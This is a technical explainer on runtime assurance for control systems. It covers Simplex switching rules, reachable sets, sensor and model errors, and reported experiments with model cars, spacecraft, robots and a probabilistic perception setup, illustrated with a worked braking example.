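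With many vehicles, each vehicle's plan has to remain compatible with plans it may not have received. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) solves this by requiring every committed trajectory to stay within a radius R of where the vehicle planned it. Suppose vehicle 2 makes a new plan that would later bring it closer than the minimum distance δ to vehicle 1. At that later time, each vehicle would be at most R from where it made its plan, so the two planning positions are less than 2R + δ apart. Vehicle 1 may have moved up to R since it planned, so the vehicles are less than 3R + δ apart when vehicle 2 plans. If their radios reach that far, vehicle 2 has vehicle 1's plan and can avoid it.

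In simulations with up to 128 vehicles, no vehicle violated a safety constraint. In the densest case, 3% of the vehicles failed to reach their goals in time because they blocked each other. Vielmetti and colleagues also tested a model predictive controller that had no backup plans. With 16 vehicles and a short radio range, its safety rate was 37.5%, because vehicles detected each other too late to manoeuvre safely. The test area was empty, which should have made the task easier.

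### What these methods assume

All these methods need a safe plan at the start, just as lookahead on a recoverable set needs a starting state in that set. The system usually meets this requirement by starting in the backup set, for example at rest. In *R3R*, a vehicle may join the others only after it has found a valid plan.

The model must also be accurate, because the monitor checks a simulated path, not the real one. If a wet road reduces the braking from 8 to 7 m/s², the car that was predicted to stop 0.75 m short of the wall hits it at about 10 m/s.

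The backup set has to stay safe for as long as the machine might remain in it. A car stopped in a motorway lane meets the mathematical definition only if the model leaves out the traffic behind it, and the F-16s' clockwise circles are safe forever only if it leaves out fuel. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the area the drone knows to be safe never shrinks, so the drone can't learn later that a place it relied on has become dangerous. They leave moving obstacles to future work.

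Moving obstacles must behave as the monitor predicts until the plan ends. The F-16 tests avoid this problem because one system commands all the aircraft. *R3R* avoids it by having vehicles share their plans, but assumes that messages arrive instantly and that neighbours never replan at the same moment. In the hallway test, gatekeeper considered up to 10 seconds of U followed by 12 seconds of S, so it relied on predictions of the obstacle up to 22 seconds ahead. If the obstacle changes speed in that time, the robot can collide even if it follows its committed plan exactly. Searching for later handovers therefore gives U more freedom but makes safety depend on longer predictions of how obstacles will move.

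## What do reachable sets add to single simulations?

A simulation follows the plant from one starting state, under one sequence of commands and with no disturbances. The real car may be a metre closer to the wall than its sensors indicate, a slope may speed it up, and U may change its command before the next check. A simulation also computes the state only at certain instants, so it can miss a violation between them. A reachable set can cover all these cases because it contains every state that could occur.

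The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape such as a box that is certain to contain the exact set. If the box doesn't touch B, no real path does either, but if the box touches B, a real path may or may not.

### A reachable set by hand

Suppose a car is 98 to 102 m from a wall, moving at 29 to 31 m/s. U is coasting, but slopes, wind and small corrections by U can speed the car up or slow it down by up to 2 m/s². In one second, its speed changes by at most 2 m/s, and it covers at most 1 m more or less than it would at constant speed. Applying these bounds three times gives the following boxes. The last column shows a simulation that starts in the middle of the first box and coasts.

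| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Simulated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 98 to 102 m | 29 to 31 m/s | 100 m |
| 1 s | 66 to 74 m | 27 to 33 m/s | 70 m |
| 2 s | 32 to 48 m | 25 to 35 m/s | 40 m |
| 3 s | −4 to 24 m | 23 to 37 m/s | 10 m |

The simulated car is still 10 m short of the wall after three seconds, but the last box extends 4 m past it. A crash is possible, since a car that starts 98 m away at 31 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 102 m in three seconds.

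These boxes apply only at whole seconds. If a chain hangs across the road 55 m from the wall, the simulated positions at 70 m and 40 m miss it, and so do the boxes at one and two seconds. To detect the chain, the monitor needs a box that covers the whole period from one to two seconds. The car moves forward throughout, so during that period its distance from the wall is between 32 and 74 m, which includes the chain.

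The boxes also contain states that no car can reach. After two seconds, for example, a car that has slowed to 25 m/s is at least 44 m from the wall, but the box includes a car at 25 m/s only 32 m away. This does no harm here, because the nearest car is also the fastest. In other plants, such impossible combinations make the boxes grow at every step.

Suppose a backup controller steers a car back to a path that has a barrier 1 m to its right. Let y be the car's position in metres to the right of the path and w its sideways speed in m/s. In a simple model, every half second y becomes y + w/2 and w becomes w/2 − y/2. The car starts 1.8 to 2 m to the left with no sideways speed. Interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest values at each step, gives:

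| Step | y | w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to −1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 to −1.8 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 2 | −1.55 to −1.3 | 1.35 to 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.875 to −0.55 | 1.325 to 1.525 |

After three steps, the real cars are all between −0.75 and −0.675, so the box is more than four times too wide. It pairs the rightmost position with the highest sideways speed, although the rightmost car is the slowest. After six steps, the box reaches 1.17 m to the right and touches the barrier, while no real car gets further than 0.84 m. A monitor that used these boxes would reject a recovery that works.

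Established tools have the same difficulty. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes a controller that moves a point to a target and updates its command 200 times a second. Simulations from both ends of the starting range settle at the target, but the sets computed by two tools, SpaceEx and Flow*, appear to grow without limit. This happens because every update adds some overestimation. The proposed remedy is to treat the controller as if it acted continuously and add an error term large enough to cover the difference.

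### Which controller does the set describe?

A monitor can use either a simulation or a reachable set to predict the system's behavior under either controller. The choice of prediction method and the choice of controller solve different problems. The table assumes an accurate model, a safe start and checks that cover the time between samples.

| | Predict U and require it to avoid B | Predict S after one step of U and require it to avoid B and end in the backup set |
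|---|---|---|
| One simulated path | Misses disturbances and can hand over too late | Misses disturbances but otherwise hands over in time |
| Reachable set | Covers disturbances but can hand over too late | Covers disturbances and hands over in time |

Computing U's reachable set more precisely doesn't prevent a late handover, because the set contains no information about whether S can still prevent a violation. In Miller and colleagues' three-state plant, the exact one-step set from q0 is {q1}, which doesn't contain qB, so the monitor still accepts U.

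### Real-time reachability for Simplex

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, predict the behavior of S. They start from what they consider the best switching rule, which predicts the next state under U's current command and checks whether S can recover from there. Simulating S beforehand from every point of a grid and storing the results would take 317 million years for 11 variables with 100 values each, at a microsecond per simulation. A year of computing would allow only about 17 values per variable.

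A Lyapunov ellipsoid takes much less computation, but its shape excludes some states, and it leaves out every state where S would reach its actuator limits. The offline method also needs a buffer inside the ellipsoid, wide enough to cover anything U could do in one control period.

Bak and colleagues combine the ellipsoid with a reachability computation during operation. U may take the plant out of the ellipsoid as long as the reachable set shows that the plant will violate no constraint and that S will bring it back. This is the rule used by the simulation-based filter, with the ellipsoid as the backup set and a reachable set in place of the single path. The computation can stop once the whole reachable set is inside the ellipsoid.

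General-purpose reachability tools were not built to run inside a control loop, so Bak and colleagues wrote their own algorithm, based on a method called face lifting:

1. It encloses the current states in a box.
2. For each face of the box, it bounds how fast nearby states can move outwards. The engineer supplies a function that gives these bounds for any box.
3. It moves the faces forward in time until one of them could leave the region where its bound holds, then computes new bounds. It repeats this until it reaches the horizon.
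4. If time remains, it starts again with half the step size, which usually gives a tighter set.

Even the first, coarse pass produces a valid over-approximation, so stopping early makes the monitor more cautious but doesn't invalidate its approval of a command.

Bak, Johnson and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum with four variables and limited motor force. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015) reports a usable region 227% larger than with the earlier approach. The best possible improvement, estimated by simulation, was 247%, so the algorithm found more than nine tenths of the region that appeared recoverable. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, describes the region as "over twice as large", so the 227% may mean 2.27 times the old size rather than 3.27 times. It also reports running the algorithm on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers.

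*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of rule to a spacecraft test platform that has to keep pointing within a fixed angle of a target direction. In the experiment, U was a person with a joystick. The monitor computes a box containing the states that the joystick command could lead to, then follows this box forward under S. It accepts the command if the boxes contain only safe states and the last one lies in a precomputed invariant set. The sets account for any disturbance torque within a known range.

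The check took about 1 millisecond, and the platform updated its controls about ten times a second. The method is fast because it simulates only two opposite corners of the box, using equations chosen so that the corners always enclose every real path. The car approaching the wall is a simple case, since the nearest, fastest car and the farthest, slowest one bound all the others.

Abate and colleagues' safety condition covers every moment until the spacecraft returns to the invariant set, but their algorithm as listed tests the boxes only at a fixed number of instants. A program that followed the listed steps literally could miss a brief violation between two instants unless it spaced them closely or added a margin.

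### The F1/10 model cars

Later work used the face-lifting algorithm to predict U instead. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, tested it on the F1/10, the one-tenth-scale race car whose monitor holds U's current command fixed. U steered, and a separate program held the speed constant. At each check, the monitor computed the reachable set for the next second and switched to the backup if the set touched a traffic cone or the edge of the track. U regained control only after its proposed commands had passed 25 consecutive checks, which took 1.25 seconds.

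Musau and colleagues call the car safe if its reachable set contains no collision within the horizon. They do not test whether the backup controller could recover from the states in that set. The backup steered towards the largest gap between obstacles, and nobody had verified it.

The one-second horizon was still a sensible choice, because Musau and colleagues based it on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. That is long enough in front of a fixed wall if the backup brakes as hard as possible, but this backup steered around obstacles, so the horizon doesn't guarantee safety here. The simulated car also had different friction from the real one and needed a longer horizon.

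Musau and colleagues tested four learned controllers. Two learned to imitate a path-following program, one from camera images and the other from laser distance measurements. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress around the track. None had seen obstacles in training. Each simulated run lasted up to a minute, and the runs with obstacles had six randomly placed cones, whose positions were given to the monitor. The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, or 6.5%. In 53 of these crashes, an imitation controller was driving at a fixed 1.5 m/s, and a longer horizon eliminated those crashes in later runs.

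One would expect this improvement if the monitor had been handing over too late. But a longer horizon also compensates for wrong friction values and for a backup that needs more room than expected, so the crashes can't be attributed to late handover alone.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs without cones, but this is weaker evidence for the switching rule than it seems, because the runs mostly tested the backup. Most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, so the reachable set kept touching the walls. On average, U was in control for only about 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the controller and settings.

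The extended study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added moving opponents. The monitor assumed that each opponent would keep its speed and direction for the next second, and it treated the opponents' reachable sets as unsafe. The new backup drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre. U had to pass 30 consecutive checks to regain control. The table gives some of the collision rates from runs with cones. Each rate is based on five one-minute simulations.

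| Controller | Opponents | Speed | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 3 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 0% |
| Camera network | 3 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 0% |
| Camera network | 2 | 1.5 m/s | 100% | 80% |
| Gap follower | 2 | 0.5 m/s | 0% | 100% |

The path follower had no collisions in any setting once the monitor was on, and the camera network had fewer. Oddly, in the last row's setting, the gap follower never crashed by itself but crashed in all five runs with Simplex, and the same happened without cones. The paper's text doesn't mention this result. It may be an error in the table, or the slow backup may have got in the way of the opponents, which drove at 0.5 m/s. But the gap follower had no collisions with Simplex at higher speeds, where the backup also took over often, which counts against the second explanation. With five runs per setting, it is hard to tell which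 is right.

A much longer horizon again eliminated all collisions, but the backup then drove far more of the time.

### Early switching can hide the gap

An over-approximated set touches B before the exact set does, so the monitor switches earlier. This can make an unsafe rule work by accident. For example, when the car coasts at 30 m/s under a monitor with a one-second horizon, the exact set extends 30 m ahead, so S takes over 30 m from the wall and the car hits it. If the tool's boxes are so loose that they extend 57 m ahead, S takes over at 57 m and stops the car with 0.75 m to spare.

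Suppose an engineer installs a faster processor, and the resulting tighter boxes extend only 43.5 m ahead. S takes control 13.5 m later and hits the wall at about 14 m/s. The monitor's predictions are more accurate, but the system is less safe, because only the error in the boxes had given S enough room to brake. If the rule had checked whether S could recover, tighter boxes would have given U more time in control without causing a crash.

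A designer can't rely on this slack, because its size depends on the speed, the horizon and the assumed uncertainty. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, allowing the car's model parameters to be wrong by 30% made the median reachable set about eight times as large, and U's share of the driving fell from 80% to 45%. Adding uncertainty in the car's measured position made the sets even larger.

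Changing the return rule or the track can also hide the problem. A backup that keeps control for at least 1.25 seconds after each alarm gives U fewer chances to reach a state from which the backup can't recover. On a narrow track, alarms come so often that U hardly drives. A test without collisions is more informative when reported with how long U was in control and how much room the backup had left at each handover.

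### When the computation misses its deadline

After each pass, the F1/10 monitor estimated whether another would fit into its 25-millisecond budget. It always finished a pass it had started, because an unfinished set might not include the part that hits a wall. If a pass took longer than estimated, the answer came late, and the previous decision presumably stayed in force until then.

With this budget, the monitor missed 2.6% to 2.8% of its deadlines on a laptop running the simulation and almost none on the real car's slower computer. The real car's narrow track explains at least part of this difference, because a pass ends as soon as the set touches an obstacle, and the set constantly touched the walls. On a wider track, the car's computer would have to finish more of its passes and might miss more deadlines.

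A monitor can also give control to S whenever a check is late. This is safe if the monitor predicts how the plant behaves under S, because the last successful check established that S could take over at the end of the current period. If the monitor predicts only the plant's behavior under U, the last check did not test whether S could take over, so the plant may already be in a state from which S will fail.

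Some machines can't tolerate late answers. For these, Lübke and Schupp (2021) fix the precision of the computation before it starts, based on the time left, instead of refining the set until time runs out. This lets them bound how long a check can take. The lowest bound in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* is 32.861 milliseconds on a small industrial microcontroller. A car at 30 m/s travels about 1 m in that time, so a designer can account for the delay by adding that metre to the braking distance.

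Recent methods, such as Jäger and colleagues' precomputed regions, reduce the monitor's work while the machine runs. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, verify an initial recoverable region at design time, then use proofs on demand to let U act for longer. If the monitor relies only on finished proofs, a slow proof reduces the time U is in control but doesn't endanger the machine.

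## What happens when the measured state or the model is wrong?

Every rule so far starts from the current state, but a real monitor has only an estimate of it, because sensors are noisy and some variables have no sensor. The equations of motion also leave out effects such as wheel slip. As one remedy, Hobbs and colleagues describe adding an unknown but bounded input to the model to represent everything it leaves out. A safety proof can then cover the errors, as long as they stay within the bounds.

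### Checking every state that fits the measurement

If the sensor errors have a known maximum, each measurement gives a set X of states that contains the true one. The only change to lookahead on a recoverable set R is that the monitor must reject U's command unless it leads from every state in X to a state in R, because the plant might be in any state in X.

The backup S receives the same faulty measurement as the monitor. A backup that only brakes does the same thing whatever the sensors report, but one that steers towards a path can steer the wrong way if the measured position is wrong. The set R therefore has to be invariant under S for every measurement that the true state could produce. The usual induction then works, because the monitor checks U's command from every candidate state, including the true one, and R remains invariant under S despite the measurement error.

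*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a filter that adjusts U's commands instead of switching to S. The sensors give a box that contains the true state. The first box must lie inside the safe set, but later boxes may extend outside it. The filter can ignore the part outside because it has kept the plant in the safe set since the start. For example, if a parked car measures its distance to a wall as 1 m, with an error of up to 2 m, the box extends past the wall, where the car cannot be.

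In the simulation, U tried to push a plant with two variables out of an octagon. The measured region partly left the octagon during the run, but the true state never did. This was an easy case. The equations show that the plant stays in the octagon if the filter sends a zero command, so even a filter without sensors could have kept it safe. With a car coasting towards a wall, a zero command could lead to a crash.

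Successive measurements can shrink X. Suppose a coasting car is 58 to 62 m from the wall, at a speed between 29.5 and 30.5 m/s. A tenth of a second later, it must be between 54.95 and 59.05 m away. If a new measurement gives 56.5 to 60.5 m, only the range from 56.5 to 59.05 m fits both. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a central monitor can compute the set of consistent histories from the measurements and the commands actually sent, without knowing U's policy, so the estimate stays valid if someone replaces U. Knowing only the measurements and commands is generally not enough when several controllers act separately, because what one controller can infer depends on what the others would have done in situations it did not observe.

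### How a small error grows

A prediction starts with the measurement error and adds the model's error at every moment. Let L be a number such that two states a distance d apart never change at rates that differ by more than L·d. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the initial error is at most ε, and the model's rate of change is wrong by at most δ everywhere, the error grows at a rate of at most L times its current size plus δ. After t seconds, it is therefore at most

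e^(Lt)·ε + (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With L = 1 per second, ε = 0.1 and a perfect model (δ = 0), the bound is 0.27 after one second and 14.8 after five. With a perfect measurement (ε = 0) and δ = 0.1, it is 0.17 and 14.7. A longer horizon therefore covers more of the future but makes the prediction less accurate, and the minimum horizon that would make the popular rule safe may be too long for a rough model.

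The bound covers the worst plant with a given L, so it can greatly overestimate the error for a particular one. A coasting car has L = 1 if its position is in metres and its speed in metres per second. If its speed reading is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the predicted position is off by 0.5 m after five seconds. Errors can shrink if a controller steers towards a fixed target. For example, if x changes at the rate −x, L is also 1, but an error of 0.1 falls below 0.001 within five seconds.

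Designers have another reason to predict S instead of U. Jäger and colleagues verify that neighbouring trajectories near their robot's path converge under the backup, so a small measurement error there shrinks over the course of the prediction. A designer can't rely on this property for a U that nobody has analyzed.

### The car with errors

Suppose a car's sensors measure its speed as 30 m/s, with an error of up to 0.5 m/s, and its distance to the wall with an error of up to 2 m. In the worst case, the car is moving at 30.5 m/s and is 2 m closer to the wall than measured. The table shows the measured distance at which S must start braking.

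| Errors the monitor allows for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 56.25 m |
| Speed | 58.1 m |
| Speed and position | 60.1 m |
| Speed and position, with brakes of 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 79.5 m |

The weaker brakes account for more than 19 of the 23 extra metres. Even with perfect sensors, the car would need 75 m to stop with them. If the monitor ignores all the errors and switches at a measured 56.25 m, the car may hit the wall at 16.7 m/s. If it allows only for the sensor errors, the car may still hit at about 15.2 m/s.

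Designers often handle such errors by accepting only states in a smaller set inside R. Hobbs and colleagues call the strip between the two sets a buffer. A buffer of fixed width suits only one speed. With all the errors in the table, the car needs about 5 m extra at 10 m/s, 23 m at 30 m/s and 39 m at 40 m/s.

Neither buffers nor better sensors fix a monitor that checks the wrong set. Even with exact measurements and a perfect model, the popular rule with a one-second horizon switches too late. If the readings are exact, adding the margins for speed and position moves the switch from 30 m to 32.5 m and lowers the impact speed only from 20.5 to 19.5 m/s.

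### Why a fixed plan spreads out

Black-Box Simplex checks a stored list of commands, and Mehmood and colleagues tested how long this check takes under uncertainty. They again used their seven robots, whose combined state has 28 variables. In one test, each robot's position and velocity could each be wrong by up to 0.1. In the other, the starting state was almost exact, but disturbances of up to 0.02 could shift every component of position and velocity at each step. The decision module computed a reachable set instead of running a single simulation. This took about 1.5 milliseconds with the state error and 2 milliseconds with the disturbances, far less than the robots' 0.3-second time step.

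The sets grew over time because the plan was open-loop, meaning the robots followed the listed accelerations whatever happened. A robot that moves 0.1 faster than measured keeps the extra speed, and after 12 steps, or 3.6 seconds, it may be 0.46 from its predicted position. Each disturbance is smaller, but if they all push the same way, they can move a robot by up to 0.64 along each axis in the same time.

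These tests measured computation time and did not show whether any plan is permanently safe. Each plan ends by applying zero acceleration forever. If the disturbances also continue forever, they can slowly turn two separating robots around and push them together. Even if the robots are separating at the highest possible speed, 4 units per second, the disturbances could stop them from moving apart in as few as 100 steps. A permanently safe plan has to work for every permitted disturbance, so no plan that ends in uncorrected drift is permanently safe.

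A plan can avoid this problem by ending with feedback control. Mehmood and colleagues mention that the plan can steer the plant into a region where a simple stabilizing controller takes over. That controller measures the state again at every step and corrects for each disturbance before the effects add up.

### Robust forward invariance

A set is robustly forward invariant under S if a plant that starts in the set stays there while S acts, under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. Suppose a drone hovers near a fixed point, and wind can push it along a line at up to 0.2 m/s. Without corrections, it could drift 12 m in a minute. S flies it back towards the point at a speed in m/s equal to half the measured distance in metres. At 0.4 m from the point, S flies at 0.2 m/s and cancels the strongest wind, so a drone that starts within 0.4 m stays there. If the position measurement can be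 wrong by up to 0.3 m, a drone 0.7 m from the point still has a measured distance of at least 0.4 m, so a drone that starts within 0.7 m stays within 0.7 m.

This property restores the guarantee when the errors are bounded. From every state in X, the monitor simulates U's command for one step, then simulates S under all permitted disturbances and measurement errors. It accepts the command if the whole predicted set avoids B and ends in a robustly invariant backup set. The proof for the simulation-based filter then applies again, because the predicted set always contains the true state.

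Hobbs and colleagues outline this version of the filter, and Abate and colleagues used it in their spacecraft test, where an optimization program computed a backup set that accounted for disturbances. A car's backup set must also account for disturbances, such as a slope in the road. A stationary car with its brakes released is in an invariant set only if the road is exactly level, so the backup has to keep the brakes on.

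The proof doesn't cover errors outside the bounds. Wider bounds make such errors less likely but cause the monitor to reject U more often. If the bounds are too wide, the designer may find no robustly invariant set.

### A proof that depended on the wrong model

Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot shows how much can go wrong when a certified region rests on a simplified model. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path, but the proof's equations omit wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. To test the monitor, the researchers reversed U's steering commands so that the robot turned the wrong way.

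In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, and its largest deviation was 0.98 m. The researchers then used Gazebo, a more realistic robot simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot. The table gives the largest deviations while the robot followed circular paths.

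| Prediction horizon | Gazebo | Real robot | Violations on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The longer horizon helped because the monitor handed over control earlier, which left room for slip and delay, but this did not make the proof valid. Jäger and colleagues call the tuning heuristic and would prefer to include the missing effects in the verified model. In a later test with a learned controller on an urban track, they used a horizon of 0.6 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. However, they had not tried that value on the circles, where only 0.75 seconds worked in every configuration.

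A longer horizon can undermine the original argument. As listed, the algorithm checks only the state at the end of the horizon. With a horizon of one period, this is the state in which S might next have to take over. With 15 periods, U could drive the system out of the recoverable region and back by the end, and S might have to take over while the system is outside it. Checking the predicted state after every period would prevent this.

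The monitor also has to estimate the path's curvature, because the certified region depends on it. It does this by fitting a circle to a window of nearby waypoints. A small window makes the estimate noisy, while a large one makes sudden bends look gentler than they are. The researchers used the large window on the real robot to avoid false alarms, and they acknowledge that it can miss dangerous bends. The violations may therefore have several causes, and the experiment doesn't separate wrong dynamics from wrong measurements.

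### Controlling the estimation error

A system can also act to keep its estimation error within the bound. *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers several controllers that run one plant together. Each controller measures only its own part of the plant and estimates the rest. The controllers communicate only when necessary, which saves energy and gives attackers fewer opportunities. But while a controller is disconnected, its estimate of the other parts can become less accurate.

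At design time, the engineer finds a set of permissible errors and a region that is forward invariant as long as the errors stay in that set. During operation, each controller uses its own measurements and a formula of the same form as the exponential bound above to compute an upper bound on the combined error. It reconnects when this bound reaches the limit, and disconnects again only after the bounds of all the controllers it can reach have fallen below a stricter threshold. The growth rate in the formula can be negative, in which case the bound levels off instead of growing exponentially.

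Wei and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe under this protocol, and they tested it on a simulated set of four connected water tanks. Over a five-second run, all four levels stayed within the required 2 m of a reference, although each controller was disconnected about 80% of the time. But the run hardly tested the safety limit, because the state never exceeded its starting value of 0.425 on a scale where 1 is the edge of the certified region. The proof also assumes that a controller reconnects as soon as its bound reaches the limit. With a slow radio link, it would have to start reconnecting earlier.

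*A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026) uses the same approach. It also protects a smaller set inside the prescribed safe set, and the prescribed set need not be forward invariant.

### Errors without a trustworthy bound

All of these guarantees assume a maximum error, and nobody can supply a trustworthy one for a learned perception system. A camera network might locate trucks to within 2 m in every test and then miss a white truck against a bright sky, leaving the monitor with no truck to apply the 2 m margin to. Some networks estimate their own uncertainty, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates can only flag outputs that may be unreliable and provide no deterministic guarantee.

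#### Probabilistic bounds

If the error has no maximum but follows a known distribution, a monitor can limit the probability of a violation. The method in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) assumes an estimator that outputs a Gaussian distribution for the part of the state that the sensors don't observe. It looks for a control strategy and a set of situations in which that strategy keeps the true state outside the failure set with at least a chosen probability at each instant up to the horizon.

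This guarantee applies to each instant separately, so the probability of a violation can be much higher over a whole run. Suppose the probability of safety is 99.9% at each of 1,000 instants, which is less than two minutes at ten checks per second. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 63%. If one error persists for the whole run, it may be only 0.1%. Both figures are valid only if the estimator reports the right distribution. A bell curve for a truck's position also assumes that the perception system has detected the truck.

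#### Checking that the model still fits

A correct bound may become wrong after the brakes wear or the road freezes. A monitor can look for such changes by comparing its predictions with later measurements. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes a library of small learned models for this purpose. Engineers validate each model for a stated range of conditions and then freeze it. While the machine runs, one component selects or blends the models, and another raises an alarm if none fits. The alarm can trigger a switch to a separately developed backup.

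The alarm depends on how large the prediction errors are, how long they last and how clearly the measurements fit one model better than the others. A broken sensor or a gust of wind can cause the same large prediction error as a change in the plant, so the error alone doesn't identify its cause. Engineers also have to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error ranges from past data, can guarantee how often the range contains the true value, but only if the new data resemble the old in a specific sense. A change in conditions can violate this assumption just when the guarantee is needed. Spotorno and colleagues also caution that thresholds based on the statistics of rare extremes are fitted values without a certified false-alarm rate.

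Blending models can also be dangerous. Suppose one model assumes a dry road, where the car brakes at 8 m/s², and another assumes ice, where it brakes at 2 m/s². An equal blend predicts braking at 5 m/s² and a stopping distance of 90 m from 30 m/s, but on ice the car needs 225 m. Spotorno and colleagues therefore recommend selecting one model when the conditions are clearly distinct. They argue for an architecture and leave its experimental validation to future work.

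Runtime assurance can make model errors harder to detect, because U may never test the part of the model that S depends on. A coasting car moves almost the same way on dry asphalt and on ice, so the predictions remain accurate. The error appears only when S brakes, and under the usual rule the car then has 56.25 m left. To detect the ice earlier, the car would occasionally have to brake hard enough to exceed the grip of an icy road. Otherwise, the monitor has to assume the road is slippery until it has evidence of better grip.

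Learned simulators are vulnerable to the same changes. Engineers can measure a simulator's error on test data, but U may take the plant into conditions that the data don't cover. If engineers estimate δ = 0.05 from the tests and L is 1, the error bound is 7.4 after five seconds. If δ is really 0.5 in the new conditions, the bound is 74, and the simulated path may still look normal. L can also be hard to determine. For a blend of models with fixed weights, L is no greater than the largest L among the models. If the weights depend on the state, as they usually do, the designer has to add a term for how quickly the weights change.

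#### Independent perception

A second perception system can protect the car from an error in the first. Bansal and colleagues pair a learned driving system with a simple obstacle detector based on laser distance measurements. The detector uses geometry instead of a neural network, so earlier work could prove that it always finds obstacles at least kx + b tall at distance x, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

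This condition gives the car a safe maximum speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. The detector then finds every obstacle at least 0.6 m high from 50 m away. If it takes a measurement twice a second, the car may travel for half a second before the detector registers the obstacle. If braking slows the car at 8 m/s², it can stop in time from up to 24.6 m/s, even if the camera network detects nothing.

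The guarantee assumes that the laser sensor works and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The detector shows only that an obstacle exists, and the original design brakes for every obstacle in view, including parked cars beside the lane.

To reduce unnecessary braking, Bansal and colleagues let the safety system use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety system still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores those beyond it. Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that this case is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, and because a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway. Under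 these assumptions, a failure of the learned obstacle detector alone still can't cause a collision.

The independence condition requires only that neither function use the other's output. Both can still use the same camera, so low sun could make both fail at once. The original design would then still brake for a truck ahead, but the new one might place the truck in the next lane and only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the higher risk and exclude double failures from the guarantee. Suppose a lane fault alone has a 10% chance of causing a system failure, an unprotected obstacle fault has a 90% chance, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the safety system. In their fault model, the probability of failure when both functions are faulty is then 10% with the original design, about 50% with the new one and 91% without a safety system.

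The four responses cover different errors in the car example:

| Response | Speed reading off by 0.5 m/s | Ice that the brakes have not yet met | Stationary truck missing from the camera's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Covered | Covered if the bound includes ice | Not covered |
| Probabilistic bounds | Covered with the stated probability | Covered only if the distribution includes ice | Not covered |
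| Checking the model's fit | Possibly too small to detect | Detected only once S brakes | Not detected |
| Independent laser detector | No help | No help | Covered below the safe speed |

The safe speed in the last cell depends on the brakes. If they deliver 2 m/s², the car with the laser detector can stop within 50 m only from 13.2 m/s or less, so the detector needs a worst-case bound on braking as well.

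## Do lookahead rules fail in experiments, and do learned rules do better?

The proofs show that a lookahead rule can fail, but not how often. Miller and colleagues looked for failures in simulation, comparing two lookahead rules with one they trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually prefers those that earn more reward.

### Leaders and followers

In every scenario, a follower tries to hold a position behind a leader without coming too close:

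- In cruise control, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. U accelerates as hard as possible when the car is behind its target point and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. S reacts in proportion to the errors in position and speed.
- In the turning scenario, the leader drives in circles. S steers much as U does but never accelerates to catch up. A variant adds a rectangular obstacle.
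- In the aircraft scenario, the follower flies among buildings and other obstacles.
- In the fleet scenario, four followers fly in a V behind the leader, and one central monitor switches all of them.

SimRTA simulates U from the estimated current state, while ReachRTA computes an over-approximated reachable set. RLRTA, the learned rule, is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs U or S.

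Miller and colleagues ran most scenarios with three variations of starting position and speed, and trained RLRTA only on variation 1. Each cell of the table gives the shortest time to collision during the run, followed by the share of time U was in control. A negative time means the follower entered the unsafe set.

| Scenario | SimRTA | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, variation 1 | 335 ms, 70% | 123 ms, 12% | 680 ms, 54% |
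| Cruise control, variation 2 | −82 ms, 66% | about −19,000 ms, 15% | 617 ms, 65% |
| Cruise control, variation 3 | −576 ms, 67% | 617 ms, 19% | 630 ms, 72% |
| Turning (3 runs) | 111 to 122 ms, 65–69% | 153 to 179 ms, 20–36% | 86 to 104 ms, 48–53% |
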